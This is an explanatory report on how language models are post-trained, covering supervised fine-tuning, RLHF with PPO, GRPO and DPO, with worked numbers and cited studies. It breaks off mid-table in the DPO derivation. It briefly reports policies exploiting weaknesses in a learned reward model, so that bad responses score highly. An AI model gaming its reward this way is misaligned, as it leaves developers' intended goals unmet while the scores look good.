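# From supervised fine-tuning and SPIN to PPO, DPO and SPPO: how language models are trained on demonstrations and preferences

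## What does supervised fine-tuning teach a model, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, in a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training data. The next stage, post-training, trains the model to answer as people want.

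Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the five methods in this report. Developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. The other four methods add a comparison between better and worse answers: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO), self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) and self-play preference optimization (SPPO). Each was designed to address a problem with an earlier method, starting with SFT.

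### Tokens, responses and policies

A user types a prompt, written x, and the model returns a response, written y. The model handles both as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

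At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already in place. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1. Real responses are much longer, so their probabilities are extremely small. For a nine-token sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, Patel gets about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. People therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the three-token example becomes −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30, which is the logarithm of 0.1.

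In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses y to a prompt x. Training changes the network's parameters, which changes these probabilities.

How far has training moved a policy, or how far is it from some target? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses,

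KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: draw responses from P, and average how much more probable they are under P than under Q, on a log scale. The result is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Order matters. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are in general different numbers, because one averages over draws from P and the other over draws from Q.

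### The loss and its minimum

SFT starts from demonstrations, each a prompt with one response that the model is to imitate. Human experts write the responses, or a stronger model does. The training loss is the average negative log-probability of those responses under the model:

L_SFT = − average over demonstrations (x, y) of log π(y|x)

SFT minimizes the same loss as pre-training, but on a far smaller and cleaner set of questions with answers. Developers can restrict the loss to the tokens of the answer.

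Take one prompt with just three possible responses, A, B and C. Demonstrators gave A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. A fine-tuned model that has not finished learning still gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each response's negative log-probability counts in proportion to how often demonstrators chose it, so the loss, also known as the cross-entropy, is

0.2 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 1.61 ≈ 1.30.

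A model with the demonstrators' own proportions would score 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 1.03, and no model can score lower. To see why, write p for the distribution of the demonstrations and split −log π into −log p plus log(p/π). Averaging over the demonstrations gives

L_SFT = H(p) + KL(p‖π).

The first term is the entropy of the demonstrations, which is 1.03 here and does not depend on the model. The second term, the remaining 0.27 for the unfinished model, is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when π equals p. Minimizing the SFT loss is therefore the same as matching the distribution of the demonstrations.

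SFT minimizes KL(p‖π), which pushes the model to cover everything in the demonstrations. A model that always answers C has an infinite KL(p‖π), because it gives zero probability to A and B, which demonstrators did write. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), is only 0.69 for the same model.

All this assumes many demonstrations for each prompt, but a real dataset usually has only one. The loss on the training prompts is then lowest when the model memorizes the data, putting all its probability on the one response it has seen for each prompt. How the model behaves on a new prompt depends on how it generalizes from the training prompts, which the formula doesn't determine.

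### What the loss cannot express

The loss has no term for a bad response. Suppose the three probabilities come from three adjustable scores through a softmax, the standard function that turns scores into probabilities. One training step on a demonstration of C then raises C's score by (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 times the step size, and lowers A's by 0.5 and B's by 0.3 times the step size. A's score falls further than B's only because the model currently gives A more probability. The step would be the same if A contained a dangerous error and B only a clumsy phrase.

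The loss also does not depend on what the model writes on its own. It is averaged over demonstrations, and within each response the model predicts the next token after the demonstrator's words, never after its own mistakes. Zeng and colleagues group SFT with behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies an expert from a fixed record and cannot gather new data with its current policy.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the objectives of SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from an outside source. Reinforcement learning minimizes the average of −A(x, y) × log π(y|x) over the model's own responses, where A, the *advantage*, is the score of a response relative to other responses to the same prompt. A is negative for below-average responses, so training lowers their probability. SFT uses neither the model's own responses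 nor negative weights.

SFT also limits how good a model can become, because the model that minimizes its loss reproduces the demonstrators' weak answers as faithfully as their good ones. Suppose all readers prefer C to the other two responses. A model with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 for A, B and C would please them far more often than the unfinished model, which answers A half of the time. Yet its SFT loss is 1.28, barely below the unfinished model's 1.30, and further training would lower C's probability to 0.5. Extra passes over the data do not remove this limit. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores leveled off or fell when SFT continued on the same dataset.

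Developers can raise the limit on what SFT can achieve by improving the demonstrations. In rejection sampling, for instance, the model generates several responses to each prompt, a person or another model picks the best one, and developers run SFT on the chosen responses. The judgement of quality happens during selection, and the SFT loss is unchanged.

### Does SFT generalize worse than reinforcement learning?

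Several research groups have tested whether these gaps matter by training the same model with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. In nearly all of their experiments, the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The results therefore compare learning from the model's own graded attempts with learning from answers it didn't produce. They are only indirect evidence about RLHF, where the reward comes from human preferences. Most of the groups used GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

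The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the debate's slogan. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, some initial SFT, then continued training it with either PPO or more SFT. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

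On the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the unseen rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game the changes were smaller, from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and to 3.4% with SFT. Chu and colleagues still found SFT necessary before reinforcement learning, because it made the model's output format stable enough to grade.

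The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may be due to the training data rather than the loss. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model could minimize the loss while ignoring the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that stated a new rule and a grader that still applied the old one. In the card game, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on 68% of these problems after plain SFT, close to its 71% on ordinary training-type problems. When the grader applied a new rule, with face cards worth 5, the model succeeded on none. It could still do the arithmetic but was ignoring the rule in the prompt.

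Varying the rules in the training prompts raised success with face cards worth 5 from 0% to 64%. Adding written-out reasoning to the demonstrations as well raised it to 93%, compared with 87% for reinforcement learning. But reasoning without varied prompts reached 91%, so the fixed prompt cannot be the whole explanation in this game. Reinforcement learning still did better on hands of five cards, 37% to 23%. The reasoning demonstrations also came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so SFT was passing on what reinforcement learning had found.

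The amount of data is another confound. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 examples, matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. When SFT used the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total, it matched or beat reinforcement learning.

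About 98,000 of those 138,000 training examples had wrong final answers, yet including them helped. This is odd because SFT trains the model to imitate every example. Hou and colleagues suggest that the failed attempts still contain sound intermediate steps. Their best mixture again relied mostly on reinforcement learning, drawing 90% of its solutions from a model already trained that way and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

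How well SFT generalizes also depends on training time. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, its gains outside mathematics were small or negative. After eight, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same data, and the trained models became more likely to answer harmful requests. The study didn't test reinforcement learning, so its results can't be used to rank the two methods, but they show that evaluating an early checkpoint can make SFT look worse than it is.

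These replies show that the slogan is not true in general. SFT can generalize to new rules and new subjects when it has enough demonstrations and they are varied enough. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because it generates such data during training.

### Does SFT forget more?

Training a model on a new task can weaken abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The evidence against ordinary SFT is stronger on this point.

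In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time. They measured the gain on that task and the average drop on others, which included mathematics and safety tests. SFT used correct responses from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to follow formatting instructions, SFT raised its score on that task by 25.2 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 27.8. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the task score by 18.4 points and lowered the average on the others by 3.4. When the same model learned an arithmetic game, SFT produced a gain of 25.5 points and an average drop of 36.4 on the other tasks, while GRPO produced a gain of 60.4 points and no average drop.

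To find the cause, the group removed the parts of GRPO one by one. Without the penalty for moving away from the initial model, forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on the instruction task. Without the advantage estimate, the gains shrank, and forgetting stayed low on most tasks. This left *on-policy* data, responses written by the model being trained, as the remaining candidate. The model also forgot far less under SFT when it wrote new responses at the start of each pass and trained on the correct ones, though a single set from the initial model was not enough.

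Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by another route. They compared four objectives on science questions, using Qwen 2.5 3B:

- GRPO, which uses the model's own responses and pushes down the bad ones;
- a simplified version that uses the model's own responses and trains only on the correct ones;
- SFT, which uses outside responses, all of them correct;
- SimPO, a preference method, which here used outside responses, good and bad.

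The two objectives that used the model's own responses preserved old abilities, while the two that used outside responses did not, whether or not they included bad examples. Forgetting in SFT therefore seems to depend heavily on the lack of samples from the model and little on the lack of negative weights.

They attribute this to how far training moves the model. A model that learns from its own responses shifts probability among responses it already produces, so it stays close to the original. In a toy task with handwritten digits, the KL divergence between the old and new model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting; for language models the figure was 71%. In the toy task they could also compute the correct labelling closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Chen, Razin and colleagues, however,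 found cases in their own experiments where this explanation failed.

SFT can introduce errors even when every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear classifier trained on correct demonstrations from a teacher that prefers some phrasings to others, such as "4" over "four". SFT fits the phrasing along with the content. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, this alone makes the classifier err on a task it had mastered, while reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness keeps its accuracy perfect. A language model is very different from a linear classifier, but the mechanism follows directly from the SFT loss, which cannot separate what is correct in a demonstration from the teacher's habits.

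Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in training. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the above-average responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each test problem, they measured how far the final success rate had fallen below the best rate reached during training. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems, the average fall was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The original order was worse in all six settings tested. As the policy changes, so do the problems and responses it learns from, and earlier successes stop appearing in the training data. Drawing data from the current model protects the abilities it had before training better than those it gains during training.

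### The five methods side by side

The four remaining methods supply what SFT lacks in different ways, and a few terms help compare them. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (the winner) and the other as worse (the loser). A *reward model* is a network trained on such pairs to score a single response. A *preference model* takes two responses and gives the probability that the first is preferred. A response's *win rate* is its probability of beating a given opponent. The *reference policy* is the model that the trained policy should stay close to, and a response's *log-ratio* is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

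The rows are ordered by idea and date. PPO appeared in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and OpenAI used it to train instruction-following language models in 2022. DPO came in 2023, SPIN in January 2024 and SPPO in May 2024. Developers do not have to apply the methods in that order.

| Method | Year | Training data | Source of the worse response | Objective | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
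| SFT | No single date; same loss as pre-training | Demonstrations | None | Raise the log-probability of each demonstration | None |
| RLHF with PPO | 2017; for instruction-following models, 2022 | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Losers in the pairs; then the policy's own low-scoring responses | Maximize the reward model's score, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy | Fixed, usually the SFT model |
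| DPO | 2023 | Preference pairs | Losers in the pairs | Raise the winner's log-ratio above the loser's | Fixed, usually the SFT model |
| SPIN | January 2024 | Demonstrations | The previous round's policy | Raise the demonstration's log-ratio above that of the model's own response | Previous round's policy |
| SPPO | May 2024 | Prompts, with a preference model to compare responses | The previous round's policy: its responses with low win rates | Fit each response's log-ratio to a multiple of its win rate minus one half | Previous round's policy |

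## How does RLHF with a reward model and PPO work?

SFT needs good answers to imitate, but as Patel notes, a person can pick the best of several responses with much less effort than it takes to write a good one. People can also judge anything the model writes, including mistakes that no demonstrator would make. In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

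### From video games to InstructGPT

The method came from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to perform behaviors that a person can recognize but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. The agents needed far more experience than any person could watch, so the group fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agents to maximize it. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the backflip took about an hour of their time. People kept judging new clips during training, which stopped the agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

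A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained agents to imitate experts and then improved them with a learned reward. RLHF for language models follows the same order.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. Their smaller model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Human judges preferred its summaries to those by the posts' own authors, which had served as its demonstrations, 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. Length accounted for part of the preference, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. For a larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of its lead over SFT.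 After a correction for length, judges still preferred that model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pre-trained model, in three stages to produce InstructGPT.

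1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The group fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
2. *Reward modelling.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The group trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict the winner of each pair.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* PPO trained the SFT model to score highly with the reward model, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

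Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between responses from SFT models.

In the first stage, the SFT loss tracked what people want only loosely. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the demonstrations, but the group trained for 16 passes because further training raised both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings.

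Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons measure the combined gains from SFT and RLHF, since GPT-3 had no post-training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what RLHF added.

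On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But PPO lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing updates on pre-training text into the PPO training.

### Turning comparisons into scores

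A comparison shows which response won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects the two. It assumes that every response has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

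where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If the three responses from the previous section, A, B and C, have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the formula predicts that readers prefer C to A 88% of the time. It predicts that they prefer C to B, and B to A, 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these predictions, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

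Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by imagining a judge who perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Whatever scores it assigns, the model cannot represent readers who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

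To build a reward model, developers typically take the SFT model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They train it on preference pairs with the loss

L_RM = − average over pairs (x, y_w, y_l) of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. If the network scores the winner one point above the loser, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. Equal scores give 0.69, and a winner one point below the loser gives 1.31. Training widens the gap in every pair, with a force of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in these three cases. The pairs that the network gets wrong therefore have the most influence.

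Each response in a ranking appears in several pairs, and when the InstructGPT group shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data. The group solved this by processing all pairs from the same prompt together. Its reward models then predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time.

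### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious goal would be to maximize the average score. RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the SFT model:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses y from π − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. When responses differ too much from those, the reward model may give high scores to bad responses, a problem called over-optimization.

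This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write out both averages as sums over all responses and combine them:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y|x) × log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)] }.

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

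Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

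| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| π* | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Always answering C earns the highest reward, but after the penalty it scores worse than no training. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. With β = 0.5, the solution is 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, close to the policy that readers preferred in the previous section. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero at any β.

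Developers can't apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ sequences of 100 tokens. Developers instead approximate the solution by sampling responses and adjusting the policy in small steps.

### PPO, step by step

OpenAI used PPO for those adjustments. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, each token counts as one action.

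At the start of a round, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every sampled token. We write π_old for the policy at this moment.

Next, every token gets a reward. The reward model scores only the finished response, and that score goes to the last token. Each token, including the last, also has a KL penalty subtracted, equal to β times the token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. These penalties add up to β times the log-ratio of the whole response, and the average of this total over many responses is β times the KL divergence. For example, if a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, β is 0.1, and the reward model's score is 1, the rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 0.96.

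To estimate how much each token contributed to the result, PPO uses a *value network*, or critic, which predicts at each position how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third, and the rewards that followed from those points total 0.93, 0.98 and 0.96. Subtracting the predictions from these totals gives advantages of 0.43, 0.38 and 0.06.

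These numbers give the first token the most credit, although the prediction hardly moved after it. Another way to estimate credit is to look only one step ahead, adding the token's own reward to the next prediction and subtracting the current one. That gives 0.05, 0.32 and 0.06, so most of the credit goes to the second token, after which the prediction jumped. Looking all the way ahead gives a noisy estimate because it depends on everything that came later, while looking one step ahead relies more on the accuracy of the value network. PPO implementations usually blend the two using generalized advantage estimation, with a setting λ that runs from 0 (one step) to 1 (all the way). Here, λ = 0.95 gives 0.41, 0.38 and 0.06. The value network is meanwhile trained to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

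The policy update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. Generating text is slow, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. One to four is common, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that Lambert last revised in November 2026. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a probability ratio,

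ρ = π(token) / π_old(token),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The ratio is 1 at the first update and drifts as the policy changes.

If PPO maximized ρ × A with no limit, where A is the advantage, a few updates on the same batch could change the policy drastically. The algorithm instead maximizes the average over tokens of

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A].

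The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5 therefore counts as 1.2. Raising its probability further would gain nothing, so the token stops influencing the update. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, as two of these cases show:

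| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Value used | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None; already much more likely |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None; already much less likely |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers its probability |

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy. Versions that replaced the clip with a KL penalty against π_old scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The policies were tiny networks learning to move from scratch, so the scores are weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model that can already write.

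The clip limits how far the policy moves from π_old on one batch of responses. Because PPO replaces π_old every round, many small steps, each within the clip's range, could still carry the policy a long way. The separate KL penalty in the RLHF objective limits this drift over the whole run, measured from a reference policy that stays fixed.

### Four networks, and what goes wrong

A standard PPO run keeps four networks loaded: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. Training updates the policy and the value network, while the other two stay frozen. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three because it leaves out the reward model. In the summarization work, the policy, reward model and value network were all the same size.

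The value network causes much of the trouble. The reward model gives only one score, at the end of a response, so the value network has to learn from that score how promising every earlier position was. According to Lambert, how the value network is initialized can make a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it from the reward model, and many later projects copied them. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters entirely separate from the policy's, because the value network's early updates to shared parameters partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pre-training.

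Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which is one reason they used one with 6 billion even for their largest policy. Because developers cap response length, some responses stop mid-sentence. A reward model may give these unpredictable scores, so developers often score only finished responses and give the rest a fixed penalty. Many also rescale rewards or advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which keeps the size of the updates steady.

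A newer source of instability is that large training runs usually generate text with one program and update the policy with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they round and order their calculations differently. The generating program may also be running a version of the policy that is a few updates old. Lambert describes a common correction, truncated importance sampling, which weights each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. The weight is capped, for example at 2, so that no single token dominates the update.

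### GRPO: comparing responses with each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value network. Instead of a prediction, GRPO subtracts the average score of all the responses sampled for the same prompt from each response's score r_i, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

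If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a decisive step gets no more credit than a routine one. A good value network could make their advantages differ.

GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, clip and reference policy, but subtracts the KL penalty from the training objective instead of from each token's reward. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update on each batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip had no effect in that run.

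DeepSeekMath justifies the change partly by the memory it saves, since a value network is typically as large as the policy. It also argues that scoring responses relative to one another suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and outperformed the SFT model it started from on every benchmark tested. These results show that GRPO works, but not that it works better than PPO.

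Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of eight answers that score 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, four correct answers would each get an advantage of 1, while a single correct answer would get 2.65. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.875, so the division doubles the first and roughly triples the second. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Lambert points out that omitting it also has a drawback, because a hard question with one correct answer may be just the kind the model should learn from. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

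Standard GRPO also has a length bias. It averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 100-token response has ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing the sum of each response's token losses by the same fixed length.

With both changes, little that is specific to GRPO remains. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO's advantage is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that uses neither a value network nor a clip.

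### Has GRPO replaced PPO?

GRPO has largely replaced PPO as the starting point for new published research. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) associate PPO-style training with early RLHF systems and describe a shift towards methods that depend less on a value network. Papers often present newer algorithms as changes to GRPO, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as a form of PPO-style training for reasoning that uses fewer computing resources.

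GRPO is also used outside mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to train a general-purpose model, and reports that it brought the model closer to human preferences and raised benchmark scores.

Zeng and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that people still use both PPO and REINFORCE. They also relay an argument for simpler algorithms, which is that PPO restricts its updates to cope with noisy gradients, and the gradients in language model fine-tuning may not be noisy enough to need this. The developers of the most advanced commercial models have not published full training details, so outsiders can't tell how many of those models still use PPO.

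Newer methods also change the clip that GRPO inherited. When a token's ratio leaves the allowed range in the direction of its advantage, the token drops out of the update. This can exclude rare but important tokens, such as those in a key step of an argument that the model was at first unlikely to write. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 1.0 and a positive advantage, GRPO with ε = 0.2 ignores the first. GSPO would compute a ratio of about 1.1 for the response and, with the same ε, keep all three tokens. Another successor, CISPO, clips the ratio but uses it only as a weight, so every token still contributes. Both methods came from organizations training very large models in which only part of the network is active for each token and token ratios are especially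 erratic.

The KL penalty has also become less common. Many developers who adapted RLHF software to reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer, have switched it off.

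## How does DPO train on preferences without a reward model?

PPO only approximates the exact solution of the RLHF objective, because the normalizing sum Z(x) is too large to compute. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula for that solution so that Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss that developers can minimize directly on preference pairs.

### From the exact solution to a loss

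The derivation starts from the exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

Anyone who knew the best policy could therefore work out the reward, apart from the last term. That term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so the term cancels:

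P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β × log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β × log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]).

This expresses people's preferences in terms of two policies, with no reward function. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and fit it to the recorded choices:

L_DPO = − average over pairs (x, y_w, y_l) of log σ(β × log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β × log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

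This is the loss for training a reward model, with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio, a quantity the paper calls the *implicit reward*.

The running example confirms the algebra. With β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the logarithm of Z is 1.03.

| Response | Reference | π* | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0 |
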